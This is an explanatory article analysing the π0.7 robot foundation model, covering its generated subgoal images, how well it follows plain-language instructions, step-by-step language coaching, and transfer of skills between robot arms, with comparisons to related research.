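Fast-WAM and G0.7 use generated images differently from π0.7.

| | π0.7 | Fast-WAM and G0.7, when they generate images |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the images | A separate model | The network that also produces the movements |
| What it generates | Three still pictures, at least every few seconds | Future video frames for each chunk |
| Effect on timing | The robot keeps moving while the generator works | Each chunk takes longer to compute |

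When Fast-WAM skips generating video, its network still has everything it learned from predicting video. π0.7 isn't trained to generate future images, so without pictures in its prompt, it loses access to what BAGEL learned from the web and from human video. π0.7 may therefore still need its pictures, even though a WAM can skip its video with almost no loss in performance.

π0.7's gains don't refute Yuan and colleagues either. Adding the pictures also adds a second model with 14 billion parameters and its own training, and that model's knowledge of language and objects may matter more than the picture format. A version of π0.7 that learned to predict images in training might get some of the same benefit without the extra processors. Ai and colleagues cite *Fast-WAM* as complementary work but don't test this option.

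The argument about speed is also weaker for π0.7, because its arms don't wait for the pictures. The pictures do need extra hardware, and they take a second or two to catch up with a new step. The hardware requirement could still rule them out for a company that wants to run a robot from a single graphics card.

Developers can improve a separate generator without retraining the model that moves the arms. *OpenWAM*, a framework from Stanford, can also use separate parts, one to predict future video and another to turn the prediction into movements. In its transfer experiments, the researchers adapted the video predictor to each new task and reused the movement part without further training.

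## How well does π0.7 follow plain-language instructions?

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 with instructions given in unfamiliar rooms, instructions worded unusually and instructions that directly conflicted with its training data. It followed them better than π0.5 and π0.6 did, but in one task it needed subgoal images as well as text. The paper plots these results without giving the values.

### Why a robot can ignore its instructions

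Suppose every recording from one kitchen shows an operator loading plates into the dishwasher, and every label is "load the dishwasher". A network can then predict every movement from the images alone, so the label doesn't improve its predictions. If a user later asks the robot to put the plates in the cupboard, it will probably load the dishwasher.

Information theory puts a limit on what an instruction can contribute:

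$$I(a;\ell \mid o) \le H(\ell \mid o)$$

- $I(a;\ell \mid o)$ is how much the instruction $\ell$ reveals about the movement $a$ beyond what the observation $o$ already reveals.
- $H(\ell \mid o)$ is how uncertain the instruction remains for someone who has only the observation.

If a scene always has the same label, the right side is 0 bits. It is about 0.29 bits for two labels that occur 95% and 5% of the time, and 2 bits for four equally common labels. π0.7's training objective is an average log-probability, so the right side is also the most that an ideal network could improve that average by using the instruction as well as the images.

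In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a robot can do tasks using images alone. They trained one model with instructions and one without on LIBERO's simulated tabletop tasks.

| LIBERO task set | With instructions | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three sets, each scene goes with a single task, so a high score is weak evidence that a model follows language. In Goal, the same bowls, stove and drawer appear in several tasks, so the model can't tell from the images whether to put the bowl in the drawer or on the stove.

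π0.5 has the same weakness after training on LIBERO. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, found that it succeeded in 96.9% of attempts with instructions and still in 51.7% with none. They then asked for different but feasible tasks in the same scenes. π0.5 did the requested task in 13.2% of attempts and the scene's old task in 60.9%. In one set of these tests, removing the object used in the old task raised success at the new one from 24.4% to 54.4%, so the familiar object had been drawing the robot away from the one in the instruction.

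Some models ignore language more than others. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test in which the robot receives the instruction for a different task. On the Object set, the model OpenVLA-OFT still picked the scene's usual object 96% of the time. The original OpenVLA depended on the instruction for an estimated 97 to 100% of its successes on every set, though that estimate may be somewhat high.

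A robot can also respond to an instruction without obeying it. In tests on Goal scenes, *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) found that altered instructions made the robot perform another task from its training data instead of the one requested. So a change in behavior when the words change is weak evidence that the robot understands them.

### How detailed labels and varied tasks help

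Detailed segment labels can make the text useful again. In recordings of table clearing, one operator might start with the cup and another with the plate. If both recordings are labeled only "clear the table", the text doesn't help predict which object comes first. The segment labels "pick up the cup" and "pick up the plate" do help, so training encourages the network to use the text.

The labels teach the model to follow instructions only if the recordings show different tasks, or the same steps in a different order, in similar scenes. If every operator picked up the cup first, an image of the full table would be enough to predict the label "pick up the cup", however detailed the label was.

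Results from π0.5 fit this explanation. Physical Intelligence trained versions of that model without parts of its data and measured how often the robot followed instructions in tests close to the training data. The full model followed them 86% of the time. The rate fell to 74% without data from other types of robot, and to 66% without the recordings from static robots in many homes. Removing web data made no difference in this test. The smaller training sets also contained fewer robot recordings, so variety may not explain the whole drop.

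Developers can also add variety artificially. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model to propose other things the robot could have done at moments in existing recordings. For example, where a wheeled robot had driven straight ahead, the new instruction might be to turn right at an orange table. A simpler policy then generated the matching movement, so the same image was paired with several instructions, each with its own movement. This doubled the success rate in navigation tests compared with training on the original data. Catherine Glossop and Sergey Levine worked on both *CAST* and π0.7, but the π0.7 paper doesn't mention using this method.

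### Fourteen scenarios in unfamiliar rooms

For the broadest of their three experiments, Ai and colleagues took robots to four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. They set up 14 scenarios, each with a sequence of three to six instructions leading to a goal. The robots had to tidy and rearrange objects, use furniture and clean up spills. The rooms were messy and offered many possible tasks, so the robots could infer little from the scene alone about what the user wanted.

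π0.7 correctly followed a much higher percentage of the instructions than π0.5 and π0.6 did. Ai and colleagues also describe its success rate as high in absolute terms.

The success rate for whole sequences can be lower than the success rate per instruction. If the robot follows each instruction with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes all $n$ instructions with probability $p^n$.

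| Success per instruction | All of 3 instructions | All of 6 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 12% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% |

These rates are invented, not read from the plot. A robot that follows nine instructions out of ten would finish a six-step job only about half the time. The measure can also understate a difference between models. A rate of 90% is less than a third higher than 70%, but the better model would finish more than four times as many six-instruction jobs.

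Failures in real rooms are probably not independent. Suppose each of the 14 scenarios has five instructions and the robot fails seven of the 70, for a success rate of 90% per instruction. The robot completes only half of the scenarios if each failure is in a different one, but 12 of 14, or 86%, if five failures are in one difficult scenario and two are in another. Ai and colleagues could settle this by publishing the number of scenarios each model completed.

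Another limitation, here and in the other two experiments, is that both comparison models are Physical Intelligence's own earlier models. The results show that the company has made progress, but not how π0.7 compares with other companies' robots. They also don't isolate the effect of the detailed labels, because π0.7 has other improvements. Comparing π0.7 with a version trained without segment labels would be a better test of that effect.

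Still, π0.5 did the requested task more often than the other two models in Fang and colleagues' main comparison, π0 (9.6%) and OpenVLA-OFT (0.4%), so it is not an especially weak baseline. However, all three had been fine-tuned on LIBERO, which may have made them follow language less well than the general π0.5 model does.

### Unusual wording

π0.7 was trained on so much data that it is hard to know how new an instruction is. Ai and colleagues therefore wrote some deliberately odd instructions for a test in which the robot rearranged objects on a desk.

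| Standard instructions | Complex instructions |
|---|---|
| Pick up the spoon | Pick up the object I would use to eat soup |
| Pick up the grapes | Pick up the fruit on the largest plate |
| Put the spoon to the left of the fork | Pick up the largest bowl on the table |

All the models did well on the standard instructions. On the complex ones, π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6, and subgoal images improved its performance further.

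This experiment separates language understanding from movement fairly well, because picking up a spoon takes the same movement whether the instruction names it or describes what it's for. Since the older models could carry out the standard instructions, they probably failed on the complex ones because they couldn't work out which object the user meant. For example, "the fruit on the largest plate" requires comparing the plates to find the largest, then recognizing the fruit on it.

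When π0.7 is given subgoal images, the image generator helps interpret the instruction, because it has to draw the gripper holding the right object. Ai and colleagues credit the gain from these images to the generator's understanding of language and objects.

Rewording the instruction might be a simpler way to achieve the same thing. If a language model turned "the object I would use to eat soup" into "pick up the spoon", even π0.5 could probably follow the instruction. Ai and colleagues don't report a comparison with this approach.

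### Instructions that contradict the data

The remaining experiment reversed two tasks from π0.7's training data. In that data, robots clear tables by putting trash in the trash can and dishes in a dish bin. For "Reverse Bussing", the robot was told to put the dishes in the trash can and the trash in the dish bin. The data also includes recordings of robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but the company had collected none of the opposite. For "Reverse Fridge to Microwave", the robot had to take a plate of frozen food out of the microwave and put it in the fridge.

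π0.7 made much more progress than π0.5 and π0.6 on these tasks. On the microwave task, it needed subgoal images to succeed.

The scores for the two tasks need to be interpreted differently. Reverse Bussing uses seven dishes or utensils and five pieces of trash, and the robot earns a point for each object it puts in the requested container. A robot that followed its old habit perfectly would score zero, and one that chose containers at random would average 50%. A score well above 50% is therefore good evidence that the robot is following the instruction.

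The microwave task has six points, one each for opening and closing each of the two doors, taking the plate out of the microwave and putting it in the fridge. The published scoring rules don't mention the order of these steps, so a robot following its usual routine could earn four points (67%) by opening and closing the fridge and then the microwave, without touching the plate. Partial progress on this task is therefore weak evidence that a robot followed the instruction. How often the plate reached the fridge would be more informative.

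### Why the microwave task needed pictures

Reverse Bussing changes only which object goes in which container. The robot has already practiced picking up plates and dropping things into a trash can, so it can combine two familiar movements. The microwave task reverses the whole sequence. In recordings of the original task, when the microwave is open with a plate inside, the robot has just put the plate there and usually closes the door next. So when the instruction is to take the plate out, the model has to follow the text even though the images strongly favor closing the door.

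A subgoal image can show the plate in the gripper, outside the microwave. π0.7 was trained to reach pictured goals with many objects, so it doesn't need a recording of this particular task.

Pictures probably also influence π0.7's movements more reliably than text does. When a scene always has the same label in training, the instruction can add 0 bits of information about the movement, by the formula above, but a real future frame can still show where the gripper should be two seconds later.

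The generator also has to follow the text, and it too trained on robot recordings. Ai and colleagues attribute its success to its earlier training on web images. Image-editing data may be especially useful because one photograph can be paired with many different requests, so a model that ignored the request would produce the wrong image.

The generator worked from the same instruction as π0.7, so the words were enough to identify the goal. π0.7 struggled to turn those words into movement when the scene suggested something else. Longer or more precise text might not fix this, because the network could ignore that text as well. But this was a single task, and more recordings of robots taking things out of microwaves might also have solved the problem.

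Another possible remedy is to apply classifier-free guidance to the instruction as well as the metadata. Fang and colleagues tried a similar method on π0.5, comparing its movements with and without the instruction. The robot did the scene's old task in 43.5% of attempts, down from 60.9%, but success at the requested task rose only from 13.2% to 16.8%. Success reached 21.7% when the comparison instead used a separately trained model that saw only images.

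So guidance was better at stopping the wrong behavior than at producing the right one. A possible reason, from *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), is that the words themselves can trigger a familiar movement, so strengthening their effect also strengthens that movement. The paper proposes strengthening the link between the words and the object in the image while weakening the direct path from the words to the movement.

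## How does language coaching take the robot through an unfamiliar task?

A robot that follows short instructions well can complete a long task it has never practiced, as long as someone tells it what to do at each step. Ai and colleagues call this coaching. Their main example is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The robot tried this first from a single command, then with a person giving each step, and then with a second model giving the steps.

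### From one command to a series of steps

With only the prompt "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. Ai and colleagues call this a reasonable attempt in the company's announcement, while The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes it as a failure. Both descriptions fit, because the robot earns one point each for opening the air fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the air fryer, so it could score 50% without loading anything.

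Ai and colleagues consider tasks like this too complex for a single command, because they have several stages and can take up to five minutes. The command describes the result but not the order of the steps, and π0.7's training data contained no demonstration of the whole task.

In a coaching session, a person watches the robot and supplies the subtask instruction in the prompt. The table illustrates how a session might go. Only the instructions to open the air fryer and pick up the sweet potato come from the paper.

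| What the coach sees | Instruction | Points when the step is done |
|---|---|---|
| The air fryer is closed | Open the air fryer | 1 |
| The basket is out | Pick up the sweet potato | None yet, because the gripper closes on air |
| The potato is still on the counter | Pick up the sweet potato | 1 |
| The gripper is holding the potato | Put the sweet potato in the basket | 1 |
| The potato is in the basket | Push the basket into the air fryer | 1 |

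The paper describes this task as cooking a sweet potato, but scoring stops once the air fryer is closed, so the robot doesn't have to set a temperature or switch the machine on.

The coach plans the steps and knows that the basket has to come out before the potato can go in. The coach also judges when a step is finished and when the robot should try again.

Retrying failed steps can make the robot much more likely to complete the task. Suppose each of the four steps works 70% of the time. With one try at each step, the robot completes the task 24% of the time ($0.7^4$). If the coach allows up to three tries per step, each step works 97% of the time ($1 - 0.3^3$), and the robot completes the task about 90% of the time. This assumes that the tries are independent and that a failed try does no damage. In practice, some failures, such as a potato rolling onto the floor, may end the attempt however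 good the coach is.

Coaching changes how π0.7 moves only by changing its prompt. The model's weights stay the same, so the robot behaves as it did before coaching if someone gives it the original command again without a coach.

The coach can't add a movement that the robot lacks. The coach can split "open the air fryer" into "grasp the handle" and "pull the basket out", but π0.7 must already be able to grasp and pull things like that handle. Smaller steps help only if each one is closer than the whole task to something in the training data.

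### Training a second model to give the steps

After several coaching sessions, Ai and colleagues fine-tune π0.7 as a high-level policy, a model that writes the next instruction. The policy that moves the arms stays the same. They don't print a formula for this training, but with ordinary imitation the goal would be

$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{\phi}\left(\hat{\ell}_t \mid o_t,\ \ell,\ h_t\right)\right]$$

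- $\phi$ stands for the weights of the high-level policy.
- $\hat{\ell}_t$ is the instruction that the coach gave at time $t$.
- $o_t$ is what the robot observes, and $\ell$ is the overall task.
- $h_t$ is the list of instructions so far.

The high-level policy outputs text, so it learns which instruction to give in each situation, not how to carry it out. For example, it learns to output "pick up the sweet potato" when the basket is open and the gripper is empty.

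The list of earlier instructions matters when two stages look alike. In another test task, toasting a bagel, the closed toaster oven can look much the same before and after the robot turns the knob. If "turn the knob" is already on the list, the next step is to get a plate.

A few coaching sessions can produce a fair amount of training data. If software takes one example a second, a five-minute session gives 300 examples, even if the coach spoke only ten times. But those examples are very similar, so several sessions with different mistakes are probably more useful than one long session. The company says only that it coached the robot "multiple times" before this training.

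Once trained, the high-level policy replaces the coach. It writes an instruction, the image generator can draw the intended result, and π0.7 carries out the instruction. According to Ai and colleagues, this made the robot significantly better at loading the air fryer on its own, without any new teleoperation.

Coaching takes much less work than training the specialists described earlier, which needed demonstrations and often hundreds of practice attempts. A coach needs to know how an air fryer works and how to describe the next step, but doesn't need to steer two robot arms by remote control. The robot still has to spend time on the task, and someone has to reset the kitchen between sessions.

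### Results with kitchen appliances

Ai and colleagues coached the robot through loading an air fryer, emptying one, and toasting a bagel in kitchens that were not in the training data. The robot data contained no demonstrations of these tasks, but how new they were to π0.7 is a separate question.

π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models, which performed very poorly even with coaching. Subgoal images improved π0.7's results further. The paper plots the scores for all three tasks without giving the values.

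The three scoring scales differ a lot. Toasting a bagel is worth seven points, which the robot earns by opening the toaster oven, inserting half a bagel, closing the door, turning the knob, fetching a plate from an overhead cabinet, taking out the toast and putting it on the plate.

Emptying the air fryer is worth only two points, one for getting all eight fake fries out and one for getting all of them onto the plate. The robot gets no points for pulling out the basket, and it could score zero if it leaves one fry behind. A robot with a low score may therefore have nearly completed the task.

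Ai and colleagues attribute the earlier models' poor results to weak language following. This is plausible, since those models failed even though the coach had already done the planning. But the test doesn't separate understanding an instruction from being able to carry it out. An older model might have understood "turn the knob" and been unable to do it. In the desk experiment, the older models could pick up a spoon when the instruction named it, so their movements were good enough for that task. There is no such check for air fryers and toaster ovens.

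Ai and colleagues then compared the coached robot with the autonomous version, in which the fine-tuned high-level policy wrote the instructions, on five unfamiliar tasks. The autonomous version roughly matched the coached one, although these results also appear only in a plot, without exact numbers.

So a model can learn to give the steps for a particular task about as usefully as the person who coached the robot. This doesn't mean it could plan a different task or do as well with another brand of air fryer. Because the model imitates the coach, it is also unlikely to score much higher than the coached robot did unless the robot's movements or the coaching improve.

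The paper doesn't compare the trained policy with the simplest alternative, a fixed script that sends each of the five instructions in the table above after a set time. Earlier research suggests that such a script would work badly.

### Where coaching came from

That research includes *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which trained one policy to write instructions for a two-armed robot and another to carry them out. A person could say "stop" and then give a correction, such as "move a bit to the left", which temporarily replaced the written instruction. Afterwards, the researchers fine-tuned only the instruction-writing policy, as with π0.7.

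The researchers tested the robot on three tasks, with 20 trials for each result. The gains in the table are in percentage points and are given as ranges because they measured success at several stages of each task.

| Task | Success at the last stage before any corrections | Gain with live corrections | Gain after fine-tuning, with nobody speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack three items into a plastic bag | 0% | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
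| Fill a bag with three trail mix ingredients | 20% | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
| Wipe gummy candies off a plate | 60% | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

A gain of 15 points is only three trials out of 20, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. The consistent direction of the results across tasks and stages is more convincing.

Before fine-tuning, the high-level policy rarely gave corrections, although its training data included them. Afterwards, it instructed the robot to open its gripper wider before another grasp, or to wiggle an object that had caught on the bag. The researchers also tried replacing the policy with the best fixed sequence of instructions they had seen. This sequence continued unchanged after a mistake, and success fell to as much as 30 points below that of the original system.

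People take a moment to react, so their corrections come late. To account for this, Shi and colleagues also saved the two seconds before each interruption. In the original training, they shifted the labels slightly so that the policy would output the next step as the current one was ending. The π0.7 paper doesn't describe how it handles such delays.

The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics, which suggests that ordinary users could coach a robot. But they relied on a movement policy that could already make many small adjustments. The recordings for the bag task alone contained 1,200 different instructions, which operators had spoken into a microphone as they drove the robot.

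Lucy Xiaoyang Shi, the first author of that paper, then worked at Physical Intelligence on *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), a system for more open-ended requests. It used a vision-language model to turn a request like "can you make me a vegetarian sandwich?" into short commands for π0. The model wrote a new command every second, or immediately when the user spoke. It could also respond to objections, for example by having the robot put a bowl back down when the user said "that's not trash."

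Few recordings include a user making such requests. The researchers therefore gave another vision-language model a camera image and a label such as "pick up the lettuce", and asked it what a person might have said beforehand, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" Training on these generated requests taught the high-level model to connect requests like these with steps. Without this training, it tended to ignore restrictions and add ingredients the user had ruled out.

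Splitting the system into two models also mattered. A single policy trained with the same invented requests often defaulted to clearing everything off the table, even when the user had asked for only the yellowish things.

Two months later, Physical Intelligence combined both jobs in one model, π0.5, and Black and colleagues included verbal instructions from human supervisors in its training data. π0.7 adds a movement policy that can follow step-by-step instructions through a task for which it has no demonstrations, so coaching can introduce a new task instead of correcting a practiced one.

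### Whether the plan or the movement fails

Coaching helps most when the robot can do each step but can't choose the next one. Evidence from the two earlier systems differs on how common this problem is.

For *Hi Robot*, Shi and colleagues also had an expert type the short commands. The robot then worked almost flawlessly, so most of its failures without the expert came from choosing the wrong step. In *Yell At Your Robot*, success was still far from perfect even with a person correcting the robot, and Shi and colleagues concluded that the robot's movements had to improve for further progress.

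The difference is probably due to how much precision each task requires. Taking a bag of candy from a shelf leaves plenty of room for error, while fitting a tape holder into a plastic bag leaves only about two millimetres. Using an air fryer is somewhere in between, because the basket is large and the potato is sturdy, but the basket has to go back into its slot fairly straight.

*CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang et al., 2026) measured the effect of naming the next step more directly. The study used a simulated kitchen and two public models, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and a world action model from the OpenWAM project. The models succeeded in 86.2% and 79.2% of attempts at single skills, but in longer tasks they often stalled, meaning they went 320 steps without progress on any part of the task.

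The team saved 500 of these stalled moments and restarted the simulation from each one several times, changing only the instruction. With the original task instruction, the robot made no further progress in 97% of restarts. Naming the correct next step made the robot 4.6 times as likely to complete that step within 320 simulation steps.

Success rose by 10.5 percentage points, from about 3% to 13%, so the multiple is large because the starting rate was low. Tao and colleagues conclude that the robot lacked the next step and not the skill, but naming the step wasn't enough in roughly seven of eight restarts. The success rates for single skills were measured from ordinary starting positions, whereas a stalled robot's arm may be in an awkward one. A coach who can also say "move back and try again" might do better than one who can only name the step.

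Naming the correct step mattered, however. In 228 of the stalled moments, rephrasing the whole task raised completion of the next step by only 1.3 points, which could be chance. Naming the wrong step made the robot finish the task less often than leaving the instruction alone, so a coach who loses track of the task can make the robot do worse.

### A vision-language model as the coach

If the robot mostly needs to be given the next step, a general vision-language model might be able to provide it without coaching sessions. Early attempts went badly. *Yell At Your Robot* tested GPT-4V, which produced an instruction to lower a gripper that was already touching the table. A year later, GPT-4o generated the instruction "pick up bermuda triangle" for the *Hi Robot* system.

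By November 2026, Tao and colleagues had better results using Qwen3.8-27B as a coach, with no extra training. Given only the camera images, it provided 91% of the benefit of a coach that always got the correct step from the simulator. It had an easier job than a person coaching π0.7, though, because it chose from a short list of steps already written for each task.

They then used the coached attempts differently from how Ai and colleagues did. They kept the successful attempts, replaced the step-by-step instructions with the original command, and trained the world action model on the result. They updated only the part of the model that predicts future video and froze the part that produces movements. The table shows the success rates on 18 long tasks in kitchens that were not used for the coached attempts.

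| Version | Coach during the test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | No | 47.4% |
| Original model | Yes | 41.9% |
| Trained on more human demonstrations | No | 49.4% |
| Trained on its own successes | No | 51.9% |
| Trained on successes with a coach that saw only images | No | 56.8% |
| Trained on successes with a coach that read the simulator's state | No | 59.3% |

The 56.8% figure is more relevant to robots like those π0.7 controls, because a real kitchen has no simulator state to read. It is still well above the result from the same amount of extra human demonstrations.

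In the second row, overall success fell by 5.5 points with constant coaching, even though the robot completed 28.7% of the attempts it had failed alone. Those successes would have added about 15 points, so the robot must have failed about 43% of the attempts it had previously completed. Some of those failures are due to chance, since a robot can succeed once and fail the next time from the same start. But the coach also replaced the instruction at every action chunk, even when the robot was doing fine and a human coach could have stayed quiet.

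Training the robot's own policy on coached successes removes the need for a second model. But keeping the policy unchanged, as with π0.7, avoids the risk that new training damages its other skills. It also keeps the steps visible as text, so a person who sees that the robot is about to close an empty air fryer can intervene.

The two approaches could also be combined. Coached π0.7 sessions produce instructions and recordings of successful movements, and a later model could learn from both. π0.7's training left such recordings out, but a company could use them in a product.

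### How much the choice of words matters

A coach also has to find words that work. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) studies this problem in π0 and π0.5 and finds pairs of instructions that differ by a single edit, have the same goal and lead to significantly different success rates. It calls the most that rewording could add to a task the oracle headroom:

$$\max_{\ell \in L_t} S_t(\ell) - S_t(\ell_t)$$

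Here $S_t(\ell)$ is the success rate on task $t$ with the instruction $\ell$, $\ell_t$ is the standard wording, and $L_t$ is the set of rewordings that keep the same goal. If the standard wording works 60% of the time and the best rewording works 80%, the headroom is 20 percentage points.

The gain from rewording an instruction is easy to overestimate, because the best of many results is partly luck. If ten wordings all have a true success rate of 50% and each gets 20 trials, the best one will score about 67% on average, which looks like a 17-point gain where none exists. One safeguard is to derive general rewording rules from some tasks and test them on others, as *Rephrase Before You Act* does. The rules are used to rewrite an instruction once, before the robot moves, and the model stays unchanged.

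This is consistent with the result that rephrasing the task barely helped a stalled robot. Some rewordings can help while others hurt, so the average effect can be small. Rephrasing the task also doesn't supply the next step.

π0.7 may be less sensitive to wording than its predecessors, since it did better on the oddly worded desk instructions. Even so, a coach who works with it for a while is likely to notice which phrases get results. "Push the frying basket into the air fryer" is close to a label in the training data, for example, and might work better than "shut the drawer". The high-level policy learns from the coach's own words, so it would pick up such phrases along with the order of the steps.

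This kind of practice could also bias the comparison with the earlier models. If the coach had settled on wording that suited π0.7 and then used it with π0.5, the older model would have been at a disadvantage unrelated to its skill with appliances. Ai and colleagues don't say how they chose the instructions or whether every model got the same ones. If several people who had never used any of the models coached each one, the results would show how much of π0.7's lead depends on the coach.

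## Can a skill recorded on one robot be used by another?

Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold T-shirts with a pair of heavy UR5e industrial arms, although the company had never recorded anyone folding laundry with them. The robot succeeded in 80% of attempts. π0.7 had trained on recordings of the UR5e doing other things and of other robots folding laundry. Roboticists call this transfer of a skill from one robot body to another "cross-embodiment transfer."

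### Why copying the movements fails

The simplest way to share a skill would be to replay one robot's joint positions on another. Suppose each of two arms has two links of equal length $L$, and the shoulder and elbow are at angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The hand is then at

$$x = L\cos\theta_1 + L\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2), \qquad y = L\sin\theta_1 + L\sin(\theta_1+\theta_2)$$

where $x$ is the distance out from the shoulder and $y$ is the height above it. With the shoulder at 60° and the elbow at −60°, an arm with 30-centimetre links has its hand 45 centimetres out and 26 up. An arm with 40-centimetre links has its hand 60 centimetres out and 35 up, so its gripper closes on air well past the shirt.

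Sending hand positions instead removes this error, because software can calculate the joint positions for each arm. But the arm still has to be able to reach the target. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) reports similar overall success rates for one grasping policy on several arms, with the lowest on the UR3e, which has a short forward reach. More training can't extend an arm's reach, but moving its base closer to the target might help.

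Differences in weight and grippers also make skills harder to transfer. A heavier arm takes longer to speed up and stop, so it follows the same targets differently, and a different gripper may need a different grasp. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same hand movement can have different physical results on two robots.

A learned policy also has the problem that the robot's body appears in its camera images. In *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, Hwang, Seo and Won (2026) measured this in simulation by swapping parts of the robot while keeping the tasks the same. They used a public version of π0.5, fine-tuned on the LIBERO tabletop tasks.

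| Simulated robot | Successes in 120 attempts |
|---|---|
| Original arm and gripper | 108 |
| UR5e arm, original gripper | 88 |
| Original arm, three different new grippers | 3, 8 and 11 |
| UR5e arm and a new gripper | 9 |
| Original gripper, made to look like a new one | 8 |
| New gripper, made to look like the original | 48 |

Changing the arm did fairly little harm, probably because this version of π0.5 outputs hand movements and the researchers matched the hand's starting position. Changing the gripper hurt performance severely, and its new appearance did more damage than its new mechanics. The opposite was true for GR00T and τ0, two other models in the same test, so there may be no single fix for every model.

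Engineers can also write rules that convert one robot's movements into another's. According to *KITE* (Wang, Jin and Fang, 2026), such rules require expertise for each pair of robots and become unreliable when a task involves several points of contact, such as folding a shirt with two grippers. π0.7 has no such rules, so it has to learn how each robot performs tasks from its mixed recordings.

### A light robot and a heavy one

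Most of the transfer tests involve two platforms.

| | Light two-armed robot | Two-armed UR5e |
|---|---|---|
| Arms | Small and lightweight | Much longer and heavier |
| Position | At one edge of the table | At the sides of the table |
| Grippers | Two-jawed | Two-jawed, made by Robotiq and relatively imprecise |
| Commands per second | 50 | 20 |
| Remote control | Easier | Harder, because the heavy arms have a lot of inertia |
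| Training data | A large share comes from similar arms | Among the least represented robots |

If skills transfer from the light robot to the heavy one, a company can record demonstrations on cheap arms that are easy to steer, then use those skills on industrial arms that can carry more.

### Six tests of transfer

Ai and colleagues tested tasks for which the target robot had no recordings. The table lists them roughly in order of difficulty.

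| Task | Source of the recordings | Robot tested | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Mobile, static and single-armed robots | Light two-armed robot | π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all did well |
| Putting a bag in a backpack | Two-armed UR5e | Light two-armed robot | π0.5 did very poorly, π0.6 and π0.7 did well |
| Stacking food containers | Two-armed UR5e | Light two-armed robot | π0.5 did very poorly, π0.6 and π0.7 did well |
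| Bagging shirts | Light two-armed robot | One UR5e arm | π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6 |
| Folding towels | Light two-armed robot | Two-armed UR5e | π0.7 succeeded and beat the earlier models |
| Folding T-shirts | Light two-armed robot | Two-armed UR5e | π0.7 succeeded and beat the earlier models |

The paper plots the scores but gives exact values only for T-shirts. Table setting is the easiest case because its recordings include several kinds of robot, so a model can learn what their methods have in common. For the backpack and the containers, the model has only one source robot to learn from, and that robot is much bigger than the one it must control.

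The scores measure task progress, so a robot can earn much of the score without finishing the task. The backpack task is worth three points, one each for picking up the small bag, grasping the backpack and putting the bag inside. A robot that does only the first two scores 67%. In the shirt-bagging task, the robot has to put two shirts in a paper grocery bag, and it can earn two of the four points by picking up both shirts without bagging either.

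The tasks also change along with the robots, so the order of difficulty doesn't separate how hard the task is from how hard the transfer is. π0.5 might have been bad at stacking containers on any robot. Ai and colleagues could distinguish the two by also reporting each model's score on the robot that supplied the recordings. The drop from that score to the score on the new robot would show how much performance was lost in the transfer.

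π0.6 already handled the backpack and containers well with a much simpler prompt, but π0.7 outperformed it when controlling the UR5e using skills recorded on the light robot. The tests don't show which of π0.7's improvements was responsible.

### When the new robot needs a different technique

In the shirt-bagging recordings, operators held the bag open with one of the light robot's arms and put the shirts in with the other. The UR5e is taller and has a longer reach, so π0.7 could use one arm to pick up a shirt and drop it into the bag.

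Ai and colleagues describe this as the model discovering a strategy suited to the new robot. That is generous, because the robot in this test had only one arm and couldn't have held the bag open with a second. But π0.7 still did the job while leaving out half of the recorded technique, which it wouldn't have done by copying the movements.

The change in folding is more interesting because the UR5e had two arms and could grasp the cloth in several ways. Operators of the light robot often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 brought the gripper straight down, which suits arms mounted at the sides of the table.

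π0.7 may have learned the vertical grasp from the UR5e recordings of other tasks rather than invented it. Those recordings may well contain many vertical grasps, and the UR5e's camera images resemble them more than they resemble the light robot's recordings. π0.7 could have learned where to grasp a shirt from the light robot and how to approach the table from the UR5e, which would still be a useful combination of skills. To test this explanation, Ai and colleagues could train a version without the vertical grasps in the UR5e recordings and see whether it tilts the gripper.

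### How pictures connect the two robots

Subgoal images significantly improved folding on the UR5e. The image generator starts from the current camera views, so it can show the UR5e's own gripper holding the edge of a shirt. π0.7 then has to move a familiar gripper to the position shown, a task it has practiced with other objects.

Ai and colleagues say that the generator builds "visual analogies" between the robots. Earlier work gives some reason to expect analogies to help. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2026) compared ways of assembling training data from different robots. In simulation, more varied data helped a model adapt to new camera angles but helped much less with new gripper shapes. For new grippers, the most helpful data was paired demonstrations, which show different robots in matching scenes or doing matching tasks. On real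 robots, changing only the make-up of the data to include such pairs raised transfer success by an average of 22.5% over large datasets without pairs.

Chelsea Finn worked on both projects, but the π0.7 paper doesn't mention collecting paired demonstrations. The generated pictures may partly replace them by showing what a step recorded on the light robot would look like on the UR5e. Comparing the pictures with real paired recordings would test this directly.

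### Joint positions or hand positions?

When Ai and colleagues tried π0.5 and π0.6 with hand positions and with joint positions, the choice made no substantial difference, although the example of the two arms suggests that hand positions should transfer much better.

A likely reason is that the models had already trained on both platforms. A network that has learned from other tasks how the UR5e's joints move its gripper can produce suitable joint positions for a new task, so software that calculates them from the gripper's target position helps little. A difference on the harder tasks may also have gone undetected because the older models did poorly on them in either mode.

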